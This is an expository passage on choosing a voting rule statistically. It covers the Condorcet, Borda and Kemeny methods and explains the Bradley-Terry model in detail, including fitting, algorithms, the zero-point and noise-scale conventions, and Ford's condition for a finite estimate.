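# The Bradley-Terry model, random utility models and the statistical choice of a voting rule

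## The problem of ranking from noisy comparisons

Ranking from noisy comparisons is a problem in statistics and in social choice, the field that studies how groups turn individual opinions into collective decisions. Several people compare a set of alternatives, which may be candidates for an office, chess players, policies or texts. Their answers conflict, and some of the conflict may come from error. A voting rule is a fixed procedure for turning any possible collection of answers into a single winner or ranking. Many rules exist, and they can produce different outcomes from the same answers. The question is how to choose among them, and whether an explicit model of people's errors can help.

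### Five voters and three alternatives

Suppose five voters rank three alternatives, A, B and C. Three put A first, B second and C third. The other two put B first, C second and A third. The collection of all the voters' rankings is called the profile. Each row of the following table shows how many voters prefer one alternative to each of the others.

| | over A | over B | over C | total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
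| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

The margin w(a,b) is the number of times voters preferred a to b minus the number of times they preferred b to a. Here w(A,B) = 1, w(A,C) = 1 and w(B,C) = 5.

A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner of this profile, meaning the alternative that beats every other one by majority. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and philosopher.

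B wins under the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda, a colleague of Condorcet's at the French Academy of Sciences, presented there in 1770. With three alternatives, an alternative earns two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for each last place. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young 1994) explains that an alternative's points on one ballot equal the number of alternatives ranked below it, so its total over all ballots is its total number of pairwise wins. The last column of the table shows these totals: 7 for B, 6 for A and 2 for C.

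A third method, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, produces a whole ranking. The distance between a ranking and a ballot is the number of pairs on which they disagree, and the Kemeny ranking is the one with the fewest disagreements over all the ballots. The ranking A, B, C matches the first three ballots and disagrees with each of the other two on two pairs (A against B, A against C), for a total of 4 disagreements. B, A, C has 5 and B, C, A has 6, while the three rankings that put C above B have 9, 10 and 11. The Kemeny ranking is therefore A, B, C.

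Each winner has a reasonable case. A majority of the voters prefer A to B, but B is first or second on every ballot, whereas two of the five voters put A last. B leads the Borda count only because all five voters rank it above C, while three rank A above C. Without C, A would lead by 3 to 2.

Condorcet made this complaint about Borda's method. In his example with 81 voters, which Young reproduces, Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and beats Jack by 60 to 21, yet the Borda count puts Paul first. Condorcet objected that the points include votes comparing Peter or Paul with Jack, which have no bearing on which of Peter and Paul is better. A defender of Borda can reply that they do, because a large win over a common opponent is a sign of strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters that favours this reply. C beats B by 11 to 10, but B beats D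 by 21 to 0 while C beats D by only 14 to 7, and B wins the Borda count by 44 points to 38. *Voting Methods* treats the dispute as unsettled, with serious theorists on each side.

How much the choice of rule matters depends on the profile. In the five-voter example, if just one of A's three supporters had put B above A, B would be the Condorcet winner, the Borda winner and the top of the Kemeny ranking. Other profiles have no Condorcet winner. In an example Young takes from Condorcet, sixty voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25, so the majorities form a cycle. The Kemeny ranking is b, c, a, which overrides only the narrowest majority, a's over b. The Borda count also puts b first, but with a second and c last.

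### Likelihood, prior, posterior and loss

Counting the ballots is not enough to decide between A and B. A statistician would ask what the ballots are evidence of and how reliable that evidence is. This requires a noise model, which specifies how probable each possible profile would be if a given answer were true.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) gives a small example of the problem. Three voters judge which of two policies, a and b, is better. Each is right with probability 2/3, independently of the others. Two favour a and one favours b.

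The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis were true. If a is better, two voters were right and one was wrong, and the probability of these three votes is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27. If b is better, one was right and two were wrong, which gives 2/27. The votes are twice as probable if a is better, so maximum likelihood selects a. The figure 4/27 is the probability of the votes if a is better, not the probability that a is better given the votes. Calculating the latter also requires a prior probability for each hypothesis.

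That ingredient is the prior, the probability of each hypothesis before anyone votes. Multiplying each prior by the matching likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the votes. With an even prior, the posterior probability that a is better is 2/3. If earlier experience had instead favoured b by three to one, the same three votes would give a posterior probability of only 0.4 that a is better, so b would be more likely to be the better option.

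Even a posterior does not fix what to do. A loss function states the cost of taking a given decision when a given state of the world is true. Go back to the even prior and suppose that a is hard to reverse, so that adopting a wrongly costs 3 and adopting b wrongly costs 1. Choosing a has an expected loss of 1/3 × 3 = 1. Choosing b has an expected loss of 2/3 × 1 = 2/3. The group should adopt b, although b is probably the worse policy. (The word "loss" also has a second use, for the quantity that an algorithm minimises when it fits a model to data. "Training loss" is the safer name for that.)

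Young's jury example shows that a rule chosen to minimize loss can be much less accurate than a simple majority. In the example, twelve jurors are each right 60% of the time, and the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. A simple majority reaches the correct verdict with probability of about 0.665, while a rule that convicts only on a unanimous vote does so with probability of about 0.501. Unanimity still makes sense for a court that regards a false conviction as much worse than a mistaken acquittal.

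When all voters are right with the same probability p, each vote for b cancels one vote for a, so the ratio of the two likelihoods is p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the margin, w(a,b). Young works out the case of a 55 to 45 vote among people who are right 60% of the time. The ratio is 1.5 to the power 10, about 58, and with an even prior the posterior probability of the majority's choice is 0.983. A vote of 505 to 495 would give the same figure, even though the majority is proportionally much smaller, because the margin is still 10 votes. For the five voters, with p = 2/3 and each pair taken by itself, the evidence that B is better than C is 32 to 1, but the evidence that A is better than B, the comparison on which the rules disagree, is only 2 to 1.

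### Two aims of voting

The calculations so far assume that one alternative really is better and that votes are evidence of which one. Voters do not always see their votes that way. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, distinguish two views of voting. In the first, voters simply want different things, there is no point in modelling where their preferences came from, and a vote is meant to find a compromise that serves their combined welfare. In the second, some alternatives are better than others regardless of what anyone prefers, each ballot is a noisy estimate of that quality, and a vote is meant to recover the correct answer.

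The search for a correct answer goes back to Condorcet's *Essai sur l'application de l'analyse à la probabilité des décisions* (1785). Condorcet assumed that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters err independently. With two alternatives, the majority's choice is then the most likely to be correct, and the probability that it is correct approaches one as the number of voters grows. For three or more alternatives, he also assumed that a voter judges every pair with the same accuracy and independently of the other pairs. He solved the case of three alternatives but, by Young's account, then became confused. Young supplied the general solution two centuries later, and it is the Kemeny ranking.

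Both conditions can fail. Voters who read the same newspaper do not err independently, and on a misleading question most of them may be wrong. A more basic objection is that there may be no correct answer. Young concedes this for conflicts of values, but argues that Condorcet's model fits many real decisions in which people share a goal and differ over the means, as when central bankers vote on interest rates or a legislature seeks the policy that will reduce crime most per dollar. Some decisions mix the two. *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) gives the example of friends voting on a restaurant, who want both a place that is objectively good and a procedure that respects everyone's opinion.

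Whether a voting rule is good depends on the aim of the vote, even when the ballots are identical. Suppose the five voters are engineers judging which of three bridge designs is strongest. Either the two who put A last or the three who put A first have misjudged it, and the rule should determine which error is more probable. If the five are housemates choosing a holiday, nobody has made an error. Two of them would be unhappy with A, so B is attractive because it is nobody's last choice, whatever the probabilities.

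"One person, one vote" is close to a moral requirement when the goal is a compromise, but when the goal is a correct answer, it is optimal only if all voters are equally accurate. Young imagines a central bank committee with two members who have been right 90% of the time and three who have been right 60% of the time. The most accurate rule weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right, so each of the stronger members gets about 5.4 times the weight of a weaker one. The two stronger members can outvote the other three if they agree, but if they disagree, the majority of the other three decides.

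If there is a correct answer, we can in principle judge a voting rule by how often it finds that answer. A compromise has no such external check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who see voting as a compromise judge a rule by properties of the procedure itself, such as whether it is sensitive to all the voters' opinions in the right way.

But the two aims sometimes lead to the same rule. With two alternatives, majority rule is the most accurate rule under Condorcet's assumptions. Grossi presents a theorem showing that, for an odd number of voters, it is also the only rule that always names one winner, treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike and never penalises an alternative for gaining support. With more alternatives, the Kemeny ranking can be justified under either aim, because it is the most probable true ranking in Condorcet's model and also a kind of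 median of the ballots.

Agreement on the aim does not settle which voting rule to use, because finding the most probable ranking is a different task from finding the most probable winner. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that the Condorcet winner is not always the alternative most likely to be best, and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best alternative.

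There are five competing views on how to choose the rule. The most familiar statistical approach is to fit the Bradley-Terry model and sort the alternatives by strength. In this model, each alternative a has a positive strength γ(a) and beats b with probability γ(a) / (γ(a) + γ(b)). Other statisticians would use the data to select a model from a wider family, random utility models, in which each voter draws a noisy utility for every alternative and ranks the alternatives by these draws. Decision theorists would state the loss explicitly and choose the decision with the smallest expected loss. A more sceptical group counts wins and assumes as little as possible about the noise. Social choice theorists begin with axioms, the properties that an acceptable rule must have, and ask which rules satisfy them.

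The five papers disagree on whether votes are noisy signals of one correct ranking or voters simply have different preferences, whether real comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry model, and how often the choice of voting rule changes the result.

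## First view: fit a Bradley-Terry score to each alternative and sort

The Bradley-Terry approach is to find the set of scores that best explains all the comparisons together. It comes from chess. If every player in a tournament plays every other equally often, the organisers can rank them by counting wins. This doesn't work when a tournament ends early or when several tournaments are combined, because a player's total then depends on how many games they played and against whom. Ernst Zermelo proposed a solution in a 1928 paper, translated into English in his *Collected Works* (2013).

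Zermelo also complained that win totals understate large differences in skill. Suppose a master beats each of 20 weak players once, and the weak players also play each other once. The master has 20 wins and the others average 9.5, so the master looks only about twice as good. The ratio falls towards 2 as more weak players join.

Zermelo gave each player a positive "playing strength", assumed that two players' chances of beating each other are in proportion to their strengths, and chose the strengths that make the observed results most probable. His paper had little influence at first. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, found no citation of it in this field before 1955. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952, and it now carries their names. Arpad Elo's chess rating system, which the United States adopted in the early 1960s and the World Chess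 Federation about a decade later, is based on the same model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, list other uses, including journal citations, wine tasting, animal behaviour and the development of large language models.

### Strengths and log-scores

In the Bradley-Terry model, a beats b with probability γ(a) / (γ(a) + γ(b)), where γ is an alternative's strength. If a has strength 2 and b has strength 1, a wins two comparisons in three. The odds that a beats b (the probability of a win divided by the probability of a loss) are γ(a)/γ(b). Only ratios of strengths matter, so whoever fits the model has to fix the scale by convention. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, so that a strength equals the odds of beating an average player.

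The second form of the model uses the score u(a) = log γ(a). The probability that a beats b is then

σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 means even odds, 0.69 means odds of 2 to 1, and 2.2 means odds of 9 to 1. Elo ratings are the same scores on a scale where a 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1.

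With n alternatives there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair could in principle have its own unrelated probability. The Bradley-Terry model describes them all with only n − 1 free numbers. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of about 136,000 comparisons among 53 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the models' answers. Those models form 1,378 pairs, and the Bradley-Terry fit describes all of them with 52 numbers. Because the same few numbers determine the probability for every pair, the fit also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. This requires a strong assumption about how the probabilities for different pairs are related.

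### Two arguments for the formula

Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen derivations of the model. Two of them are especially useful for judging what it assumes.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1955 that odds should multiply along a chain of comparisons. If a beats b at odds of 2 to 1 and b beats c at odds of 4 to 1, then a should beat c at odds of 8 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model follows from this rule. For any reference alternative r, let γ(i) be the odds that i beats r. The odds that i beats j are the odds that i beats r times the odds that r beats j. This product is γ(i) × 1/γ(j), or γ(i)/γ(j), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

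Hamilton and colleagues report a justification for multiplying odds that Thomas Jech gave in 1983. Suppose a and c never meet, and we compare each of them once with b. If a beats b and b beats c, we count a win for a over c. If c beats b and b beats a, we count a win for c over a. Otherwise we reserve judgement. With the odds above, a wins with probability 2/3 × 4/5 = 8/15 and c wins with probability 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15, so the odds are again 8 to 1. Jech claimed that this is the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament. Hamilton and colleagues consider that a little bold, and it does seem too strong. An older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone uses the normal curve where Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve, and in that model odds do not multiply exactly. In this example, a's chance of beating c is about 90% under Thurstone's model and 89% under Bradley-Terry.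 The two models usually produce very similar fits, so the multiplication rule is perhaps best seen as a convenient version of a weaker idea, that distances between alternatives add up.

The other argument supposes that we know only how often each pair was compared and each alternative's expected total number of wins. Many tables of pairwise probabilities would match those totals. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a single comparison that i wins with probability p, it is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2 and zero when the result is certain. Choosing the table with the greatest total entropy means assuming as little as possible beyond the totals.

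To find that table, attach a multiplier u(i) to the constraint on each alternative's expected wins. A small increase in p(ij), the probability that i beats j, changes the entropy of that comparison at the rate log((1 − p(ij))/p(ij)). It also raises i's expected wins and lowers j's by the same amount, which contributes u(i) − u(j). At the maximum these effects cancel, so

log( p(ij) / (1 − p(ij)) ) = u(i) − u(j).

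The multipliers are the log-scores, and the formula is again Bradley-Terry. In *To stay discovered*, Aldous and Kolesnik (2018) prove a result that they trace to Harry Joe (1988): when every pair meets once, every possible set of expected win totals comes from some Bradley-Terry model, apart from limiting cases such as a group of players who are certain to beat everyone else.

However, Aldous and Kolesnik point out that the same reasoning, with a different function in place of entropy, leads to a model built on the Cauchy curve. This curve has much heavier tails than the logistic, and the model can also match essentially every set of totals. So the argument singles out Bradley-Terry only if we already accept entropy as the right measure of how much a model assumes. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the psychologist Duncan Luce doubted that it was the right measure for human choices.

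### The likelihood and the wins equation

The usual way to fit the model is maximum likelihood. If the comparisons are independent, their joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities. In the five-voter example, A beat B three times and lost twice, and this pair contributes the cube of γ(A)/(γ(A) + γ(B)) times the square of γ(B)/(γ(A) + γ(B)). Multiplying in the other two pairs and collecting terms gives the likelihood

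γ(A)⁶ γ(B)⁷ γ(C)² / [ (γ(A) + γ(B))⁵ (γ(A) + γ(C))⁵ (γ(B) + γ(C))⁵ ].

The exponents on top are the total wins of A, B and C. The exponents below are the numbers of comparisons for each pair. In general, writing n(ij) for the number of comparisons between i and j, the logarithm of the likelihood is

Σ wins(i) log γ(i) − Σ n(ij) log(γ(i) + γ(j)),

where the first sum runs over alternatives and the second over pairs. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each strength is zero:

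wins(i)/γ(i) − Σ n(ij)/(γ(i) + γ(j)) = 0,

with the sum now over all the opponents j of i. Multiplying by γ(i) gives the wins equation,

wins(i) = Σ n(ij) × γ(i)/(γ(i) + γ(j)).

Each term on the right is a number of comparisons times the probability that i wins each one, so the right-hand side is i's expected number of wins under the model. The best-fitting strengths make every alternative's expected wins equal its observed wins. Zermelo noticed this in 1928, and the entropy argument starts from the same condition.

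Given the numbers of comparisons, the likelihood depends only on how many wins each alternative has, not on which opponents it beat. If instead one voter ranks A, B, C, three rank B, A, C, and one ranks C, A, B, the win totals are still 6, 7 and 2, so the fitted strengths are the same as for the original five voters. But B now beats A by 3 to 2 and replaces A as the Condorcet winner. The new profile reverses one win for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A.

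Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed in 1963 that only this model has this property. Hamilton and colleagues reproduce the argument that if win totals contain all the information about the strengths, then reversing such a cycle must leave the likelihood unchanged, which implies that odds multiply. A supporter of the model would see this as an advantage, on the grounds that wins that run in a circle cannot be evidence about who is stronger overall. Condorcet would have objected that win totals don't show who won the direct contest between A and B.

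Applying the likelihood to ballots also raises a technical problem, because the five voters' fifteen pairwise verdicts are not independent. A voter who ranks A over B and B over C must also rank A over C. Fang and colleagues explain that statisticians often break rankings into pairs and treat the pairs as independent anyway, knowing that the model is then not quite right. The resulting scores are still usable estimates, but the product above is not the true probability of the ballots.

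### Fitting the five-voter example

The wins equation has no general solution in closed form. Rearranging it gives the classical iteration,

γ(i) = wins(i) / Σ n(ij)/(γ(i) + γ(j)).

The strengths appear on both sides, so we start with a guess on the right-hand side and compute better values on the left. If all three strengths start at 1, every denominator is 5/2 + 5/2 = 5, because each alternative has five comparisons with each of two opponents. The new strengths are 6/5 = 1.2 for A, 7/5 = 1.4 for B and 2/5 = 0.4 for C. After rescaling so that B has strength 1, A has 0.86 and C has 0.29. A second round gives 0.80 and 0.23. Each further round roughly halves the remaining error for A, and the values converge to 1 for B, 0.74 for A and 0.21 for C.

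Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why the procedure never makes the fit worse. The log-likelihood is awkward to maximise because its terms −log(γ(i) + γ(j)) tie the strengths together. The tangent line to this curve at the current values lies below the curve everywhere else. Replacing each such term with its tangent line therefore gives a simpler function that equals the log-likelihood at the current strengths and never exceeds it. Each strength appears separately in this function, and maximising it gives exactly the classical iteration. Any increase in the simpler function therefore raises the log-likelihood by at least as much.

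The next table compares the fit with the votes.

| pair | observed wins for the first | expected wins for the first | fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 of 5 | 2.1 | 42% |
| A against C | 3 of 5 | 3.9 | 78% |
| B against C | 5 of 5 | 4.1 | 82% |

A's expected wins add up to 6 and B's to 7, as the wins equation requires, but within each pair the expected wins differ from the actual wins. Although A beat B 3 to 2, the model gives A only a 42% chance against B, because B won every comparison with C while A lost two of five. With one strength per alternative, the model cannot favor A over B and also give B the better chance against C, so under the fitted model part of A's record against B is luck.

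Sorting by score makes B the winner, but the data favour B only weakly. If we force A and B to have equal strengths, the best fit puts C at a quarter of their strength, and the likelihood is only about 7% lower than at the maximum.

### With equal schedules, the order is the Borda order

There is a general reason why B also won the Borda count. Suppose that every pair has the same number of comparisons, m, and that a finite best fit exists (the next section gives the condition). Let a and b be two alternatives with γ(a) greater than γ(b). Against any third alternative c, a's chance of winning is γ(a)/(γ(a) + γ(c)), which grows with γ(a), so a has a better chance against c than b has. When a and b are compared with each other, a's chance is above one half and b's is below it. Since every pair is compared m times, a has more expected wins in total than b.

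In the fit, each alternative's expected wins equal its observed wins, so a also has more observed wins. By the same reasoning, alternatives with equal strengths have equally many wins. Sorting by strength therefore gives the same order as sorting by total wins, which on complete ballots is the Borda order.

Glickman credits Zermelo with the first proof and notes that Lester Ford found it independently in 1957. He adds that Bühlmann and Huber proved a converse, that among models in which the chance of winning depends on a difference of scores, only Bradley-Terry has a maximum-likelihood order that always agrees with the order of total wins.

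On complete ballots, then, this view supports Borda over Condorcet because it models error differently. Condorcet's model, which leads to the Kemeny ranking, assumes that every pair is equally hard to judge, however far apart the two alternatives are. Bradley-Terry assumes that close pairs are harder to judge, so a lopsided result against C is also evidence about how A compares with B. The choice between Borda and Kemeny depends partly on which assumption is closer to the truth.

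With complete ballots, sorting by Bradley-Terry score gives the same order as a Borda count. The fitted scores also show how far apart the alternatives are. On these ballots, A's score is much closer to B's than to C's.

### With unequal schedules, the order can change

The case for the model is much stronger when some pairs meet more often than others. Suppose A beats B in 20 of 30 comparisons, B beats C in 240 of 300, and A never meets C. B has won 250 of its 330 comparisons (76%), and A has won 20 of its 30 (67%). Sorting by win rate therefore puts B first, and sorting by number of wins does so by a wider margin.

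But B's record consists mostly of wins over a weak opponent, and B lost two-thirds of its comparisons with A. The Bradley-Terry fit gives A strength 2, B strength 1 and C strength 0.25. By the wins equation, A's expected wins are 30 × 2/3 = 20, B's are 30 × 1/3 + 300 × 1/1.25 = 250, and C's are 300 × 0.25/1.25 = 60, which all match the record exactly. The model ranks A first and predicts that A would beat C with odds of 2 × 4 = 8 to 1, or 89% of the time, although the two were never compared.

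Under a fair schedule, where each alternative meets both of the others equally often, the fitted model predicts that A would win 78% of its comparisons, B 57% and C 16%. Hamilton and colleagues describe a formulation by David Firth that expresses this rate as an alternative's observed wins divided by its "effective" number of matches, which counts an easy match as more than one and a hard match as less. If we require the result to equal the alternative's average chance of beating each of the others, we recover the wins equation.

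The example has 330 comparisons, but only the 30 between A and B determine the order of those two. The 300 comparisons between B and C determine how far C lies below B and carry no information about A. They would affect A's position only if A were also compared with C, as in the five-voter example. With 20 wins in 30, the order of A and B is likely but far from certain.

Correcting for the schedule also requires an assumption about how the pairs were chosen. Fang and colleagues note that the usual analysis assumes this choice is independent of the alternatives' strengths, but that the two may be linked in real networks.

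### Faster algorithms

The classical iteration needs only a few rounds for three alternatives but can be slow for thousands, and several faster methods now exist. Newman rearranges the wins equation so that the numerator of the update counts each win over j with weight γ(j)/(γ(i) + γ(j)), and the denominator sums 1/(γ(i) + γ(j)) over the losses only. A win over a strong opponent then counts for more from the first round on. In simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, the classical iteration took 1,270 rounds on average to reach a set accuracy, and Newman's took 12. The gain was smaller on real data. The classical iteration took 911 rounds and Newman's took 22 for 9,097 photographs that people had compared by apparent age, and they took 49 and 15 rounds for a season of American football.

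*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) shows that Newman's iteration reaches this speed only if one updates the strengths one at a time and uses each new value immediately. If one updates them all together, the iteration may not converge. Fang and colleagues find this risk in data where the alternatives nearly split into two groups, with members of each group compared only with members of the other, as students are with exam questions.

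Ordinary optimisation methods such as gradient ascent also work, because the log-likelihood is concave in the log-scores, so any local maximum is a global one. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) shows that the classical iteration converges at essentially the same rate as gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood, and proposes an accelerated version. The Elo system in effect takes one small gradient step after each game. A winner gains a tenth of the maximum adjustment if their predicted chance of winning was 90%, and nine-tenths if it was 10%.

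Spectral methods estimate the scores another way. In the Rank Centrality algorithm of Negahban, Oh and Shah, a token moves from one alternative to another at a rate proportional to how often the second beat the first, so over time it spends more of its time on strong alternatives. If the rates are the true Bradley-Terry probabilities, the share of time it spends on each alternative is proportional to that alternative's strength. This is because the traffic between any two alternatives i and j then balances, since γ(i) × γ(j)/(γ(i) + γ(j)) is the same in both directions.

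With real data the rates are estimates, so the answer differs somewhat from the maximum-likelihood fit. For the five voters, it gives strengths of 1 for B, 0.92 for A and 0.23 for C. A method that Fang and colleagues call iterative Luce Spectral Ranking uses these values to adjust the rates and repeats the calculation. One repetition brings A to 0.74, and further repetitions converge to the maximum-likelihood strengths. The survey also reports a two-step spectral method from 2025 that, under suitable conditions, is as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples.

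### Scores that depend on features

So far every alternative has its own free score. The score can instead depend on what is known about the alternative or the occasion. Hunter gives the example of home advantage, where one multiplies the home team's strength by a common factor θ and estimates θ along with the strengths. More generally, the software package described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* allows a log-score to be a weighted sum of an alternative's features, such as a wine's price, age and sugar content. Once the weights have been estimated, one can score a new wine from its features before it has been compared with any other.

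If we replace the weighted sum with a neural network, we get the reward models used to train language models on human preferences. A reward model is a function r that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. We assume they pick x over y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), which is Bradley-Terry with r(x) in place of u(x). The training loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), so minimising the average loss over all comparisons maximises the likelihood. The loss is 0.69 if the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

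Fitting a separate score for each response would be useless for this purpose. The HH-RLHF dataset, which records human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, has about 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, so a typical response is compared with only one other. Fang and colleagues explain that scoring all responses with a shared function avoids this problem, because a comparison between two responses also informs the scores of others with similar features.

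## What the comparisons must contain for the scores to be determined

A parameter is identifiable if no two of its values give the data the same distribution. If two sets of scores imply the same probability for every possible result, further comparisons cannot distinguish them. Even identifiable scores may have no finite maximum likelihood estimate, because the likelihood of the observed results can keep rising as one of the scores tends to infinity.

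Fang and colleagues note that much of the literature assumes identifiability without defining it. They define it relative to the comparison graph, which has a point for each alternative and a line between any two that someone has compared. Identifiability depends only on this graph, whereas whether an estimate exists also depends on which alternatives won. Comparing the same pairs more times never makes unidentifiable scores identifiable, but it usually produces an estimate where none existed, because an alternative with a finite true score will eventually both win and lose.

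### The zero point

Since only ratios of strengths matter, adding the same constant to every log-score changes no probability, so the scores need a constraint. Two common choices are to set the log-score of a reference alternative to zero, or to make all the log-scores sum to zero, which makes the geometric mean of the strengths one. Other linear constraints also work if their weights don't sum to zero. Requiring u(A) − u(B) = 0, for instance, would force A and B to have equal scores and still leave the overall level free.

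The next table gives the five-voter fit under both constraints. The standard errors are rough because they come from the usual large-sample formula, which treats the fifteen pairwise comparisons as independent.

| | score with B at zero | standard error | score with sum zero | standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.31 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| C | −1.55 | 0.90 | −0.93 | 0.53 |

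B leads A by 0.31 in both columns, and the standard error of that lead is 0.79 in both. The standard errors of the individual scores differ between the columns. When B's score is fixed at zero, A's score is the difference between A and B, so its standard error reflects the uncertainty about both.

Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, prove that the sum-to-zero constraint gives the smallest total variance of the estimated log-scores. Let u(i) be the scores that sum to zero. Any other valid constraint subtracts a weighted average of these scores, M, from each of them. If the constraint sets a reference alternative to zero, M is that alternative's score. The variance of u(i) − M is the variance of u(i), minus twice its covariance with M, plus the variance of M. The covariances add up to zero over all n alternatives, because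 their total is the covariance of M with the sum of the scores, which is always zero. The total variance therefore grows by n times the variance of M. In the table, the total variance is 0.73 with the sum at zero and 1.43 with B at zero.

In their example, a survey during the pandemic, 52 members of a university department compared 21 online activities. The software used "Virtual Meeting" as the reference because it came first in the data. Only 8 of the 750 comparisons involved it, so every other activity had a very wide confidence interval. When the scores were instead made to sum to zero, "Virtual Meeting" had the wide interval and most of the others were narrow.

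Wu and colleagues recommend the sum constraint for this reason, and it is the better default for a chart of single scores. But it doesn't add any information about which of two activities people prefer. To judge that, readers need the standard error of the difference between their scores, which is the same under every valid constraint and which a chart of single scores doesn't show.

Adding features of the alternatives to the model can again leave the scores undetermined. Suppose each wine has its own free score and the model also includes a weight for price. Raising that weight by 1 and lowering each wine's free score by its price changes no probability, so the data cannot separate the effect of price from the free scores. Fang and colleagues point out that features that vary from one comparison to the next, such as home advantage, can avoid this problem, because a fixed score for each alternative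 cannot reproduce their effect.

### The noise scale

The unit of the scores is also a convention. In a random utility model where each utility is a score plus noise, doubling both the scores and the noise leaves every ballot unchanged, so the ballots determine the scores only relative to the noise. Bradley-Terry fixes the unit by using a logistic function with a fixed slope, and *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) does so by estimating only the centre of each noise distribution and holding the rest fixed.

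This limits comparisons between separate fits. Say that expert judges prefer one essay to another 88% of the time, and casual readers do so 73% of the time. The fitted gaps are 2 and 1. The experts may see a larger difference in quality, or they may see the same difference with half the noise, and the votes fit both accounts equally well. (Identifiability becomes harder still when one set of votes mixes several kinds of voter, a problem that comes up later.)

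### Groups that never meet

Suppose two chess clubs each hold a tournament, and no member of one ever plays a member of the other. Adding 5 to every score in one club doesn't change the probability of any result in the games that were played. The data can be used to rank the players within each club, but the position of one club relative to the other is arbitrary. A single constraint, such as making all the scores sum to zero, doesn't fix this and can hide it, because the software may still print a joint ranking.

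A single game between the clubs is enough to make the scores identifiable, because a connected graph with one valid constraint always identifies them. But one game is very little evidence and may not produce a finite estimate.

### Ford's condition

In 1957, Lester Ford gave the exact condition for a finite estimate. However the alternatives are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Equivalently, in a graph with an arrow from i to j whenever i has beaten j at least once, it must be possible to get from any alternative to any other by following the arrows.

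To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that for some split, no member of group J has ever beaten a member of group I. If the groups have never met, we can add any constant to one group's log-scores without changing the likelihood, so the estimate is not unique. If they have met, I won every time. Adding a positive amount t to the log-score of everyone in I then raises the probability of each of those wins from σ(u(i) − u(j)) to σ(u(i) − u(j) + t). Probabilities within each group stay the same, because both scores move together or neither moves. In this case no finite set of scores maximizes the likelihood, because we can always increase it this way. Hunter gives the same argument by doubling the strengths in I.

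The condition is also sufficient. If the highest and lowest log-scores differ by D, then some neighbouring pair among the n alternatives, ordered by score, must differ by at least D/(n − 1). By Ford's condition, some alternative below that gap has beaten one above it, and the model gives that result a probability of at most σ(−D/(n − 1)). The likelihood cannot exceed this bound, which falls towards zero as D grows, so the scores that maximise the likelihood must lie within a bounded range. They are unique once we fix the zero point, because the log-likelihood is then strictly concave when the graph is connected.

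For the five voters there are three splits to check. For the split of A from the rest, A has beaten both B and C, and each of them has beaten A. For the split of B from the rest, B has beaten both A and C, and A has beaten B. For the split of C from the rest, both A and B have beaten C, and C has beaten A twice but never B. The condition holds, but only because two voters put A last. The argument above also gives a crude bound on the spread of the scores. Equal scores give the fifteen verdicts a likelihood of 2⁻¹⁵, and any scores spread over more than 20.8 give a lower likelihood, so the maximum-likelihood scores have a spread of at most 20.8, and their actual spread is 1.55.

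On complete ballots, the condition fails exactly when all voters rank the same group of alternatives above the rest. Suppose the two dissenters change their ballots to B, A, C, so that all five voters put C last. A still beats B by 3 to 2. C wins no comparisons, but any positive strength gives it an expected number of wins above zero, so the wins equation has no solution. If A has strength 1.5 and B has strength 1, the probability that C loses all ten of its comparisons is 0.45 when C's strength is 0.1, 0.92 when it is 0.01, and 0.992 when it is 0.001. C's log-score falls from −2.3 to −4.6 to −6.9 over these three values, and the probability keeps rising as the score falls further.

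When voters unanimously place C below the others, the ranking is not in doubt, but the votes cannot determine how far below C is. Azari Soufiani and colleagues show that this problem isn't peculiar to the logistic curve. For random utility models in which only the centres of the noise distributions are unknown, the set of best-fitting scores is bounded if and only if Ford's condition holds.

### What survives when the condition fails

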